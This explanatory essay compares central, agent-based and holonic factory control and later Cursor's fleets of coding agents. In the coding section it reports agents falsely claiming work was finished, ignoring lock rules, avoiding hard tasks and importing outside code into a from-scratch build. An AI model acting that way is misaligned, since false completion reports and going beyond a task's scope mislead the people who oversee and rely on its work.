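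They then simulated a real car-parts plant with ten production stages and up to seven machines per stage. They used real processing and failure times but had to invent some other data, including how quickly the plant learned. The flexible central system performed best overall. Flat control coped with gradual changes, but a sudden switch to a new product at high demand left it with a large backlog. Its prices reflected recent demand for the old product, so machines responded slowly to the new one. Ma and colleagues suggest that forecasts would correct this. Flat control did better than fixed cells when demand was about 57% above normal and the plant made both products at once.

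Of the two systems with a central scheduler, one handled long repairs fairly well and the other very badly, mainly because its fixed cells didn't allow jobs to move to another machine. In this case, the rigidity that critics blame on central control came from a restriction on routes, which engineers could relax without giving up the scheduler.

### Is there a best degree of autonomy?

Comparing the two extremes can't show whether something in between would be better. A research centre in Bremen studied this question from 2004 to 2012. *Autonomous Control of Logistic Processes* (Schukraft, Teucke and colleagues, 2021) describes its main hypotheses, which were that central planning would do at least as well as autonomous control in static conditions, that autonomous control would do better in highly complex ones, and that performance would depend on the degree of autonomy. The researchers mostly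 used a simulated plant with three stages of three machines each, and the largest had ten stages of ten machines each.

In 2008 Windt, Böse and Philipp reported that performance improved as autonomy increased, but suggested that it peaked at a certain level of autonomy. Fully decentralised systems did worse because their behaviour became chaotic. Ma and colleagues saw no chaos in their flat system in 2019, but they deliberately tested only the extremes, so they couldn't have found a peak in between.

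In *Autonomously controlled production systems*, Scholz-Reiter, Görges and Philipp (2009) built simulations from real production data and gradually raised the number of elements that controlled themselves. At each step, they compared three strategies with conventional control. Windt and colleagues later cited this work as showing that more autonomy improves performance, without mentioning a peak. Together, the studies make it plausible that performance peaks at an intermediate level of autonomy, but they don't establish where that peak lies or that every plant has one.

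The scale causes another difficulty because it reduces autonomy to a single score. That score, from a Bremen catalogue described by Windt and colleagues, combines 13 criteria covering how a system makes decisions, processes information and carries out decisions. Two plants could have the same score even if one let machines choose the sequence of jobs and the other let jobs choose their routes. An engineer who learned that a medium score was best would still have to work out which decisions to leave to the machines.

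Researchers had similar trouble with combinations of central planning and autonomous control. According to Blunck and Bendul, Grundstein and colleagues varied how the plant released orders and which local rule it followed, but found no conclusive relationship between these choices and performance. *Evaluation System for Autonomous Control Methods in Coupled Planning and Control Systems* criticises existing evaluation systems for being mainly qualitative and disregarding the planning system. It proposes separate measures of complexity, autonomy and performance, with performance including how closely production follows the plan.

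The Bremen group had clearer results on disturbances. In *Potentials and Limitations of Autonomously Controlled Production Systems*, Scholz-Reiter, Görges and Rekersbrink (2011) concluded that autonomous control did better than classical planning in highly dynamic situations, but worse in well-defined ones with less change. Görges and Freitag (2019) found that autonomous control had the same advantage under highly dynamic conditions at port terminals for new cars.

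Complexity alone seems to matter less than the hypotheses assumed. According to Ma and colleagues' summary of a 2010 Bremen test, a central scheduling rule did better regardless of complexity, but autonomous control was preferable when jobs had several stages and conditions kept changing. Central planning may therefore suit a large plant with stable orders better than a small one with constant interruptions.

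### When each form has the advantage

A simple calculation helps to explain why disturbances matter so much. Suppose central planning increases output by a fraction g over local decisions while a plan is in force. After each disturbance, the plant stands idle for a time c while the scheduler computes a new plan. If disturbances come every T minutes on average, central control produces more as long as:

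c / T < g / (1 + g)

If central plans are 10% better, replanning can take up to about 9% of the time between disturbances. That gives the scheduler about five and a half minutes if there is one disturbance an hour, or 55 seconds if there is one every ten minutes. If the plans are only 2% better, it has just over a minute with one disturbance an hour. Most plants keep working during replanning, so they can usually tolerate longer delays.

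The calculation fits the different results for central control. In the ADACOR2 benchmark, the top level took time to replan, and hierarchical control suffered most from breakdowns. In the 2019 Bristol study, rescheduling was instant, and flat control did not improve relative to central control as failures increased. Faster computers should therefore favour central control, unless the plants or the disturbances grow as well.

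Flat control also needs alternatives to choose from. It did well in Bristol's tests when repairs were long and other machines could do the work, but poorly when some operations had only one machine. Agents can't route jobs around a single bottleneck machine, and the order in which jobs use it affects the whole plant. A central scheduler can account for those effects and prepare for changes known in advance, such as a new product replacing an old one on a set date.

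The case for holonic control is strongest in plants that are usually predictable but sometimes have serious disturbances. ADACOR2 matched the hierarchy in stable conditions and beat it during breakdowns, which neither pure form did. But this evidence comes from ADACOR2's own designers and a simulation of one small cell, so it is weaker than the clear ranking suggests.

Few of these experiments compared flat control with a central scheduler that searched for good schedules and took a realistic time to do so. Ma and colleagues left a comparison with advanced central systems to later work. Most of the plants were also small, although central scheduling should be hardest in large ones. Tests outside simulation are even rarer. *A comparative experiment of control architectures* describes one in Amsterdam that ran distributed and hierarchical control in a scale-model factory for circuit boards.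 The two systems came from separate projects, so they differed in implementation as well as architecture.

A fairer test would run every form of control on the same plant, with the same information and disturbances, and count the time each spends computing and communicating in its results. It would also test each decision rule under every structure that can use it, and include the best scheduler available for the plant. These comparisons would show how much of any advantage came from the rule and how much from the structure.

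## Why factories did not adopt agent-based control widely

In 1999 DaimlerChrysler installed a production system in Stuttgart in which software agents representing the parts and machines negotiated which machine would do each job. It performed almost exactly as its designers had predicted and ran for five years, but the company never built a second one. Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of factory controllers, developed agents for years but found few buyers. Only warehouses adopted cooperating machines in large numbers, and they still made some of the main decisions centrally.

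### The cylinder-head line in Stuttgart

DaimlerChrysler's system machined cylinder heads for diesel engines. The company built it as a bypass beside an existing high-volume line, so a failure would not have stopped production. At least two machines could do each operation. Three parallel conveyors and a set of switches let a part skip a busy machine, come back to it later, or go to another.

*Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) describes a control system that gives an agent to every part, machine and switch. It works much like a contract net. When a part leaves a machine, the part's agent invites bids for the remaining operations. Each bid gives the number of next operations the machine can do and the number of parts it is already responsible for. The part's agent chooses the machine with the fewest parts, and uses the number of operations only to break ties.

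The count of parts includes finished ones that have no next machine yet. If a mill with a limit of five parts has two waiting to be milled and three finished but stuck, it stops bidding. Parts that need the mill then stay on the counts of the machines before it, until those machines reach their limits and stop bidding too. Eventually the loader stops admitting new parts. This slows intake before the conveyors jam, which matters because a jam can last long after its cause has gone.

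Because limits like these can cause deadlock between full machines, a full machine still bids, but attaches a warning. A part that would have to move against the main direction of production may accept such a bid if it has no other offer. The receiving machine then exceeds its limit by one, but the machine that the part left has one fewer, so the total stays the same. Bussmann and Schild proved that this mechanism can't deadlock. They also proved that the total stays within its limit, as long as parts can enter each loop in the production flow at only one point.

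In a simulation with real cycle times and breakdown patterns, 36 machines finished 70.54 parts an hour over 63 hours, 99.7% of the theoretical maximum of 70.73. DaimlerChrysler's existing lines reached at most 75% of theirs. Tests on the real bypass gave nearly the throughput the simulation had predicted.

The agents were responsible for only part of that difference. If ten machines stand in a row without buffers and each works 97% of the time, the whole row runs only 0.97^10, or about 74%, of the time. If every part could switch to another machine instead, the plant would keep about 97% of its capacity. Much of the gain in Stuttgart probably came from the duplicate machines and extra conveyors, which a central controller with a good rule could also have used. Bussmann and Schild also tested a more irregular mix of products and found the performance satisfactory, but they couldn't calculate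 the optimum for comparison.

DaimlerChrysler later moved the system, added two machines, and kept it running until that type of cylinder head went out of production. For nearly all its later systems, the company chose gantry loaders, which carry parts between machines on an overhead beam. These raised productivity by a similar amount and cost less, but offered little flexibility. That little flexibility was usually enough, because a line rarely makes more than two or three major variants at once.

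### Rockwell's steel mill and cooling system

Rockwell's first industrial project was at a mill that rolls hot steel into rods and cools them in a series of water boxes. Each recipe specified particular boxes, and if one of them was broken, the operators didn't run the recipe, even when other boxes could have done the job. *Holonic and Agent-Based Control* (Hall, Staron and Vrba, 2005) describes how Rockwell's agents found a substitute. Each box had an agent that assessed its condition and bid for part of the cooling. A central program simulated the result and requested new bids until the simulated steel cooled at the required rate.

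The agents performed very well in tests, but they only recommended settings to an operator. Rockwell considered direct control too dangerous for people and equipment. Releasing the system for production would have required testing every recipe with every possible set of boxes. For a mill with ten boxes and 50 recipes, that would have been more than 51,000 tests.

In its second project, Rockwell developed agents for the US Navy that would keep chilled water flowing through a ship after a missile strike. The first version put all the routing decisions in one agent, so the system depended on that agent surviving. The second divided the calculation among several agents, but they exchanged so many messages that finding a route could take a very long time. For the third, the engineers asked what a single valve needs to know to decide whether to open. They wrote a few simple rules and gave them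 to every valve, then did the same for the chillers and the equipment to be cooled. This version was simpler, and engineers could extend it by adding more copies of the agents.

Rockwell spread the agents over 23 controllers and demonstrated them on a land-based Navy test system. But Hall and colleagues report that few of the company's customers showed real interest in agents. The company's researchers were still publishing on the subject six years later. *Rockwell Automation's Holonic and Multiagent Control Systems Compendium* (Vrba, Tichý and colleagues, 2011) reviews its methods, tools and applications.

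### Warehouses, where robot fleets did spread

Kiva Systems, an American company founded in 2003, built low robots that drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the goods. Amazon bought the company in 2012 for $775 million. In 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, a total that includes several other types of robot.

Kiva's founders described their software as a multi-agent system, but a central job manager decided which robot would bring which shelves to which picking station, instead of leaving agents to bargain over customer orders. Each robot's agent then planned its own route. In factory-control terms, this is a layered system in which the upper level allocates work and the lower level decides how to carry it out. Amazon has since added more central coordination. In 2025 it introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that manages traffic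 across its robots, and said the model would cut their travel time by 10%.

Warehouses also avoided several problems that factories had. The robots were interchangeable, so any of them could replace a broken one. Kiva supplied the robots and the software together, which left less old equipment to connect. Customers saved money from the first day because workers no longer had to walk between shelves. Kiva's success therefore shows that companies will buy large fleets of partly autonomous machines, but not that they will give up central allocation.

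### The lack of guarantees

Researchers have offered many explanations for why few factories adopted agent-based control. Past deployments help us judge these explanations, because some projects removed a supposed barrier and still few others adopted the approach.

Hall and colleagues note that engineers have no formal procedure for turning a factory's requirements into rules for individual agents. They also cannot derive the whole system's behaviour from those rules. Rockwell relied on simulation instead, and building the simulation took at least as much work as building the control system. Karnouskos and Leitão (2016), in *Key Contributing Factors to the Acceptance of Agents in Industrial Environments*, add that decision-makers are reluctant to accept behaviour that nobody designed or predicted.

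This objection applies to conventional control too. In a centralised version of the Navy's cooling system, an engineer would have had to program a response to every combination of failures, which is impractical. But a conventional controller will often stop after an unforeseen failure, while an agent system may try something new, which is a serious risk in a steel mill.

The lack of guarantees explains why Rockwell's agents only gave advice at the mill. It explains DaimlerChrysler's decision less well, because the company chose something else even though the Stuttgart system had a proof against deadlock, good test results and years in production.

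### Paying now for flexibility later

Hall and colleagues say that the computing hardware for agents costs almost nothing compared with the machinery, but that the duplicate equipment or flexible transport agents need for rerouting may be too expensive. They suggest this may be why agents spread faster in information technology, where agents need little new equipment.

A factory pays for flexibility at the start but gets much of the benefit only when products change. Suppose a flexible line costs €2 million more than a rigid one and will save €3 million at the next product change. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year and the change comes after three years, the saving is worth about €2.25 million today. If the change comes after five years, the saving is worth about €1.86 million, less than the extra cost. If there is a 30% chance that the change never happens, the saving after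 three years is worth only about €1.58 million on average.

This is the most convincing explanation for what happened in Stuttgart. The system's designers concluded that its costs were certain but its main benefits were only potential. Gantry loaders raised the company's productivity by a similar amount without the cost of the extra flexibility. The explanation also fits Kiva, whose customers saw a return without having to wait for a reconfiguration.

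This explanation is weaker for factories that already have spare equipment. The steel mill had more cooling boxes than most recipes needed, so the agents could have increased output without new machinery, but the obstacle was safety.

### Existing controllers, standards and skills

Most factory machines run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeat a fixed program many times a second. Karnouskos and Leitão write that connecting agents to PLCs is usually a separate and expensive job in each plant. They also note that most attempts to link agents with older software reached only its databases, not its planning or scheduling functions.

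Three sets of standards cover parts of the problem:

| Standard | What it covers | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA (Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents) | How agents behave and exchange messages | Leaves out many industrial requirements |
| IEC 61131-3 | Languages for programming PLCs | Doesn't cover negotiation between agents |
| IEC 61499 | Software blocks for real-time control | Less widely used, and suited only to limited control tasks |

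The German guideline VDI/VDE 2653 defines an agent in terms that automation engineers can use, but a shared definition doesn't make two suppliers' agents work together. Rockwell, for example, followed the FIPA standards for messages between agents but wrote the content of those messages in its own job description language.

Rockwell tried to spare its customers most of this trouble. Its agents ran inside the company's existing controllers, and engineers programmed the real-time part in ladder logic, then the most popular PLC language in North America. Routine maintenance therefore needed no new training. Customers still showed little interest, so difficult integration can't be the whole explanation.

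The shortage of skills was harder to overcome. Hall and colleagues say that engineers learn to think of a program as running from start to finish on one computer, and find it difficult to design many small sets of rules that together produce the right result. Most automation systems have to last more than ten years, so a factory that wanted to be able to change how its agents behaved would need someone with this skill throughout that time.

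Pulikottil, Estrada-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-based manufacturing*, found a similar gap when they questioned about ten people, mostly managers, at European manufacturers. Almost all the companies relied mainly on PLCs, whereas researchers often ran their agents on hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi. At most of the companies, the person who changed or installed machines had little or no programming skill. None of the companies had shop-floor staff who were familiar with agent-based systems.

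The same companies could have benefited from more flexibility. More than half needed over an hour to switch a line to another product, and most took more than a week to install a new machine. The survey had too few respondents to give reliable percentages for industry, but it suggests that many manufacturers had hardly heard of agents, rather than having considered and rejected them.

### Few evaluations and better alternatives

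A manager considering agents would have had little evidence to base a decision on. Chirn and McFarlane, in *Evaluating Holonic Control Systems*, suggest that the shortage of comparisons with conventional control partly explains the low adoption. They proposed a method for judging how well a design copes with reconfiguration and tried it on a laboratory assembly system. More than a decade later, Karnouskos and Leitão still reported a lack of benchmarks.

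Better evaluations might not have led more factories to adopt agent-based control. No form of control performed best under all conditions in the comparison experiments, so after a fair test, some factories might have bought agents and others a better scheduler.

Agents also had to compete with methods that kept improving. For example, faster computers and optimisation software reduced the disadvantage of rescheduling centrally. Pulikottil and colleagues name other alternatives that could offer similar benefits, including cloud-based systems and networks of connected devices.

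Agents may also suit only part of a factory's work. Karnouskos and Leitão cite an estimate that 30% of control tasks and about 60% of diagnostic tasks would benefit from agents. They consider agents unsuitable for tasks with strict real-time limits, where a late response counts as a failure, but useful for slower tasks such as production planning.

### A survey of 118 people

For *A Survey on Factors That Impact Industrial Agent Acceptance*, Leitão and Karnouskos asked 118 people about the barriers to adoption. Half worked at universities, about a quarter in industry, and most of the others at research centres or smaller companies. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

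Among managers, 83% called industrial agents a promising approach, compared with 69% of engineers and developers. Managers were also more likely to consider agents mature enough for production (72% versus 55%). But 61% of managers said the usefulness of agents still needed to be proved in practice, and only 11% disagreed.

Support among respondents was strong for using agents in simulation and equipment monitoring. They were divided on real-time control, which 69% of engineers and developers but only 23% of researchers expected to succeed.

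On costs, 89% of managers agreed that maintenance and long-term support affect whether industry accepts agents. For return on investment in the short and medium term, 61% agreed and 22% disagreed. At DaimlerChrysler, however, the return was decisive. The survey may understate its importance because managers were asked about agents in general and didn't have to choose between two price quotes for a production line.

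The percentages imply small groups of about 18 managers and 29 engineers and developers. Roughly 15 of the managers and 20 of the engineers and developers found agents promising, so the gap would have disappeared if three of those managers had answered differently.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers distributed the survey through a technical committee on industrial agents, relevant conferences and mailing lists for agent developers. More than 80% of the respondents had at least four years' experience with agents. The survey therefore shows what people close to the field believed about its difficulties, but not how many factories had considered agents, why particular companies turned them down, or what managers outside the field thought.

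The survey answers also don't support a confident ranking of the barriers, because most respondents agreed with almost every statement, whether it concerned cost, standards, security or better algorithms. Karnouskos and Leitão later analysed the same 118 answers statistically and concluded that all eight groups of factors they examined mattered. Since their analysis used the same data, it isn't independent confirmation, and it doesn't show which problem a supplier should solve first.

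### Were the ideas absorbed under other names?

Some researchers reply that counting agent systems underestimates the influence of this work. Since about 2011, German industry and government have promoted Industry 4.0, a programme for connecting machines, products and software throughout a factory. One of its central ideas is the cyber-physical system, a piece of equipment with its own computing and communication, which closely resembles a holon.

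Derigent and colleagues listed ten key enablers of Industry 4.0 and found that holonic designs partly fulfil them. Karnouskos and Leitão also see cyber-physical systems as a new opportunity for agents. But they describe the progress since the Stuttgart line as "at best incremental", which suggests they didn't yet regard the new systems as a success for agents.

Part of the holonic programme has spread under new names. A modern machine may keep a digital record of its own state and share it with other equipment, as a PROSA resource holon does. But factories seem to have adopted this communication more readily than they have let agents refuse a job or choose another route. Munkelt and Krockert (2018) note in *Agent-Based Self-Organization Versus Central Production Planning* that Industry 4.0 favours self-organisation, but that current planning systems usually plan centrally.

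### How ready language-model agents are for industry

Language models have given factories a new reason to consider agents. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) screened 2,341 publications and selected 88 that described a working application or case study. Most of the systems in those publications use large language models, and some also process images or sensor data.

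The researchers rated each system on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, 4 to 6 cover laboratory tests and demonstrations, and 7 to 9 run from a system prototype to operational use. Of the 88 systems, 14 were in the lowest band and 66, or 75%, were in the middle one. Only eight, or 9.1%, were in the top band, with evidence related to deployment. The share in routine use could be smaller, because that band includes prototypes. Only 19 of the 88 publications concerned production and manufacturing control. The others dealt with areas such as power grids, engineering design and logistics.

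These figures probably understate what companies are doing now. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that firms often keep successful systems confidential. They also ran their search in September 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. But they left out purely conceptual work, and including it would have increased the share at the lowest levels.

The new agents also do different work. Henkel and colleagues recorded the purposes of each system, often several per publication, and compared them with an earlier review of industrial agents:

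| Purpose | Share in the earlier review | Share among the new agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 35.6% | 6.5% |
| Scheduling | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Dispatching | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Control | 15.3% | 10.0% |
| Monitoring | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Process optimisation | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| User assistance | 0% | 30.9% |

These are shares of all recorded purposes, so they fall when a system has more purposes. Planning still appears in 15 of the 88 publications, or 17%. The two reviews also chose their publications differently, but the change is still large. Negotiation, the basis of the Stuttgart line, appears in three of the 88 (3%), compared with about 42% in the earlier review. Henkel and colleagues suggest that unreliable output may have discouraged researchers from using the new agents for planning. They still consider conventional algorithms better for well-defined calculations such as scheduling.

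Several of the old barriers recur in the limitations that the publications report:

- Predictability is still a problem, and in one respect it is worse. A machine agent with fixed rules normally gives the same answer to the same input, whereas a language model may not. Invented facts and unstable output account for 33 of the 308 limitations that Henkel and colleagues counted.
- Integration accounts for another 20, including the difficulty of converting data between factory software and text. A further 17 concern agents that misuse tools or write commands that don't run.
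- The most common limitation, with 44 mentions, is that researchers tested a system only in simulation, in a laboratory or on a narrow task. Better benchmarks are also among the most frequent requests for future work.

These counts measure how often researchers mention a problem, not how much harm it does. A single safety risk can keep an agent out of a plant even if few publications discuss it.

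Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, argues that the method used to keep earlier machine agents safe won't work for language-model agents. Designers largely relied on fixing in advance which messages the machine agents could send and which choices they could make. A language-model agent can propose a workaround that its designer never considered, which is useful after an unusual breakdown but makes the agent much harder to certify.

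Cost remains a barrier. Many of the new agents assist people, so a factory can benefit from them without first buying duplicate machines, but it pays for computing each time an agent works and may have to wait for the answer. Computing costs and delays account for 29 of the reported limitations. Skills may be less of an obstacle than before, since people can question an agent in ordinary language. But 22 of the limitations concern models whose behaviour changes with the wording or format of an instruction, so someone still has to learn to instruct them reliably.

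Companies have started with work where mistakes are easier to catch. Zhang mentions Siemens's industrial "copilots", which help engineers with design. Verdantix's *Rockwell Automation Fair 2025 Shows How Autonomous Operations Can Truly Scale* reports that Rockwell is adding six AI agents to Plex, its factory-management software, for tasks such as quality checks and recommendations based on production data. Zhang reports that China's government has set a target of 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. That count won't distinguish agents that control production from agents that, like Rockwell's at the steel mill, only advise the people who do.

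## What coding fleets of hundreds of agents showed

At the steel mill, Rockwell's agents could only advise, because a wrong setting might injure someone or damage the equipment. Engineers can usually undo a bad change to a program, so in 2026 several software companies let fleets of language-model agents write and combine code with little help from people. Cursor published the most detailed accounts. It tried four ways of organising a fleet while building a web browser, then tested a revised fleet in July.

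A coding fleet works on a repository, which holds a project's code and history. Each agent usually edits its own copy and then adds its finished changes to the shared version as a commit. Git, the standard program for this, combines commits automatically unless two agents have edited the same lines. In that case it reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide what the combined code should be.

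### Twenty agents and one locked file

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, started the browser as a personal project and asked a single agent to plan and build it. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent lost track of its work and often announced success far too early. Running several agents on parts of the plan was faster but not much better, because the agents could not communicate.

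Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first fleet design in which all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. To claim a task, an agent locked the file, wrote down its claim and released the lock, so no two agents could take the same task. Twenty agents did the work of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock.

Suppose a task takes an agent ten minutes, and the agent holds the lock for four of them. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so a fleet of any size can finish at most 15 tasks an hour, the output of two and a half agents working alone. Halving the time each agent holds the lock would double that limit, but adding agents would not raise it. Cursor's fleet had no boss, but every claim passed through one file, which became the kind of bottleneck that critics of central factory control had warned about.

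The agents also misused the lock. Some failed while holding it or never released it, and others changed the file without holding it. Better instructions didn't help. A lock that expired, like the Leuven group's reservations, would have freed the file after an agent failed, but it wouldn't have prevented agents that were still running from holding the lock too long.

Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but it revealed that the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and that none took responsibility for a large part of the browser. This is a form of myopia. A small change makes sense for one agent because it is less likely to conflict with other work, but some agent has to build the hard parts of the browser. By contrast, a lathe's agent would bid for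 any job its machine could do, unless its designer had programmed it otherwise.

Lin plausibly blames the lack of hierarchy for this caution, but Cursor tried only one kind of flat fleet, and it was badly designed.

### A rigid pipeline and an overloaded lead

Next, Lin gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote the whole plan, an executor took charge of it, and workers carried out the tasks. At the end of each round, a judge decided whether to start another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker. If 19 of 20 workers finish in ten minutes and the last one needs an hour, the workers are busy for only about 21% of their combined time.

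The plan was also fixed for the round, so when a worker discovered a problem, other agents could continue in a useless direction until the next round began. Factories had the same trouble when a breakdown made a schedule obsolete. Building a browser is more like running a factory than solving a single scheduling problem, because the work keeps revealing new tasks.

In the third design, Lin removed the separate planner and the judge. The executor did the planning too and could revise the plan at any time. To keep it from drifting, he had it rewrite its notes instead of adding to them, and summarise its work when its context window filled up. Even so, it paused at random, stopped starting workers, wrote code itself and reported that it had finished when it hadn't.

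Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs. It had to plan, explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and judge whether the project was complete. An overloaded central factory scheduler gets slower but still follows its rules, whereas the executor stopped doing parts of its job, which is harder to plan for.

### Recursive planners and isolated workers

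The fourth design separated planning from execution again, but allowed many planners. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. When part of its job is large enough, it creates a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part and can create subplanners of its own. Workers pick up the tasks that planners write. Each worker works on its own copy of the repository and doesn't communicate with the others.

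When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a report that includes any concerns and any departures from the task. The planner can then write new tasks without waiting for the other workers to finish. Responsibility therefore stays as clear as in the pipeline, but the fleet doesn't work in rounds.

This is close to what Dilts, Boyd and Whorms call a proper hierarchy, since information travels up and down but not sideways. Machines in such a hierarchy have to wait for new commands after a disturbance, but Cursor's workers wait less because they decide for themselves how to do a task. If a worker fails, the fleet loses only that task.

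The browser fleet ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports that about 2,000 agents were active at the peak, with roughly 300 on each machine. In a demonstration, one machine had nine planners and 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 tasks per planner. Lin told Willison that most commits caused no conflict, because the planners divided the work well.

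The agents still made some questionable local decisions. One needed the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs inside web pages, but other agents were still writing it. The agent imported an existing engine, QuickJS, and planned to remove it later. A holon is similarly supposed to look for an alternative when a machine is busy. But the browser was supposed to be built from scratch, and Lin's instructions hadn't said which outside code the agents could use.

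### Removing the integrator and accepting errors

Cursor had originally given the fleet an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, to protect quality across the project and stop hundreds of workers from merging at once. The integrator became a bottleneck. At 1,000 commits an hour, a single integrator would have 3.6 seconds for each. Lin tried new instructions, then removed the role and let workers merge their own changes.

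Removing one bottleneck can expose another. When hundreds of agents compiled the browser at once, turning its source code into a runnable program, they overloaded the disk. In a later run, the agents split the code into many packages. They spent far less time waiting for compilation and got several times as much done. To make a comparable change, a factory would have had to buy machines or rebuild its conveyors.

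The fleet also slowed down when Lin required every commit to be free of errors. A misspelt name could stop everyone. Workers then left their own tasks to fix it, and many overwrote one another's repairs. This is herding, since each worker reacted sensibly to the same signal. Under the strict rule, the fleet also behaved like a production line without buffers, where one stopped machine soon stops the rest.

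Lin therefore allowed small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Suppose one commit in 100 breaks something. At 1,000 commits an hour, ten errors appear every hour. If agents repair each one after six minutes on average, one error is open on average, and if errors arrive at random, the code has no errors about 37% of the time. If repairs take half an hour, five errors are open on average and the code has no errors less than 1% of the time. In both cases the number of errors stays stable, as Lin says it did, but the program can still be broken almost all the time, so Lin recommends a separate clean-up before any release.

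### What the browser was worth

The first version that Cursor published needed such a clean-up. embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, tried to compile it and got 34 errors. None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly, and the project's automatic checks were failing. Cursor soon added build instructions, and Willison used them to get a working browser window. It could load pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly and with JavaScript switched off. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

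Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The code scored 2.1 for architecture because its components depended too much on one another. The firm sells the tool that produced these scores, but the results fit Lin's own account of a design that reached its limits.

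A much smaller project makes it less clear that Cursor's browser needed a fleet. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes directed a single agent for three days to produce 20,000 lines of code that displayed web pages. The code used no outside packages, although it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Cursor's browser had well over a million lines. The two projects differed in scope, so comparing them doesn't test one agent against a fleet, but it does show that commits and lines of code are poor measures of progress, just as machine activity is a poor measure of a factory's performance.

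### Rebuilding SQLite with the same models

In July 2026 Cursor ran a more informative test. It asked its old fleet and a revised one to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet. Lin graded the results with millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about. Each pair of runs used the same models and had four hours.

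The new and old fleets were each tested with four combinations of models. In two, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the work. In the other two, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 did the planning and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the work. After four hours, the new fleets had passed between 73% and 85% of the queries, and the old ones between 11% and 77%. The new fleet did better with every combination and eventually passed the whole suite each time.

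The way the fleets worked differed even more:

| Measure | Models | Old fleet | New fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 in about two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code | Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code | Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

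Cursor stopped the old Grok fleet before it had run for two hours because its conflicts were still accelerating. By then it had made about 68,000 commits, roughly 70 times the new fleet's pace, which implies that the new fleet made only about 1,000 in its first two hours. If the new fleet continued at that rate, it could have had as many as one conflict for every two commits, compared with about one per commit in the old fleet. Much of the improvement seems to have come from needing far fewer commits.

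Cursor had also replaced Git with its own version-control system. The new system probably helped the new Grok fleet because every change passes through it, so collisions first become visible there, and Cursor built several of its new coordination rules into it. The system can handle around 1,000 commits a second, but that capacity can't explain the fleet's success, since the fleet averaged about one commit every seven seconds.

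Costs ranged from $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as planner to $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles. In the cheapest run, the planners produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost. Lin argues that only a few decisions, such as how to divide the task, need the strongest model. But the workers under Fable 5 used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8, so a capable planner doesn't guarantee a cheap run.

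### Five failures and their fixes

Lin calls it split-brain design when two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. In a database, for example, one part might store a missing value as a special marker and another as empty text. Each part could pass its own tests but fail when joined to the other. The old Grok fleet produced three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Valckenaers and colleagues had illustrated the same failure with railways of different track widths.

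To fix this, Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions themselves and to check that no two branches below them will decide the same question. Van Brussel and Valckenaers advised designers to commit as late as possible, but that advice has a limit here because once hundreds of workers start building, different workers may give different answers to a question the planner left open.

Two planners that know about each other can still disagree and keep reversing each other's changes to the same files. The fleet is then busy but makes no progress, like the wheelchairs in the corridor. Merging the files can't settle the disagreement, so agents now record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that relies on a decision links to the document, and the compiler checks the link. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the links carry the result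 to the affected code. Leuven's damping rules made orders switch plans less often, whereas Cursor's documents are meant to remove the reason for switching.

Ordinary merge conflicts needed a different fix. In January Lin wrote that workers could resolve conflicts themselves, but by July he thought they were bad at it. Resolving one properly meant stopping to learn what the other agent was doing, but in practice a worker overwrote the other change or gave up its own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts for both sides, much as the corridor's holon assigned time slots to the wheelchairs. This restores part of the integrator's job, but the new agent handles only conflicts, so most work doesn't have to wait for it.

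Agents changed some files so often that the files grew enormous and became bottlenecks for the fleet. In the old Grok run, 1,173 different agents worked on the most contested file. Each added a little code, and none had a reason to keep the file small, which is an example of social myopia. Workers can now flag an oversized file, and the system blocks new commits to it while an outside agent splits it into smaller ones. The Stuttgart line also stopped admitting parts before its conveyors jammed, but DaimlerChrysler couldn't split an overloaded machine the way an agent can split a file.

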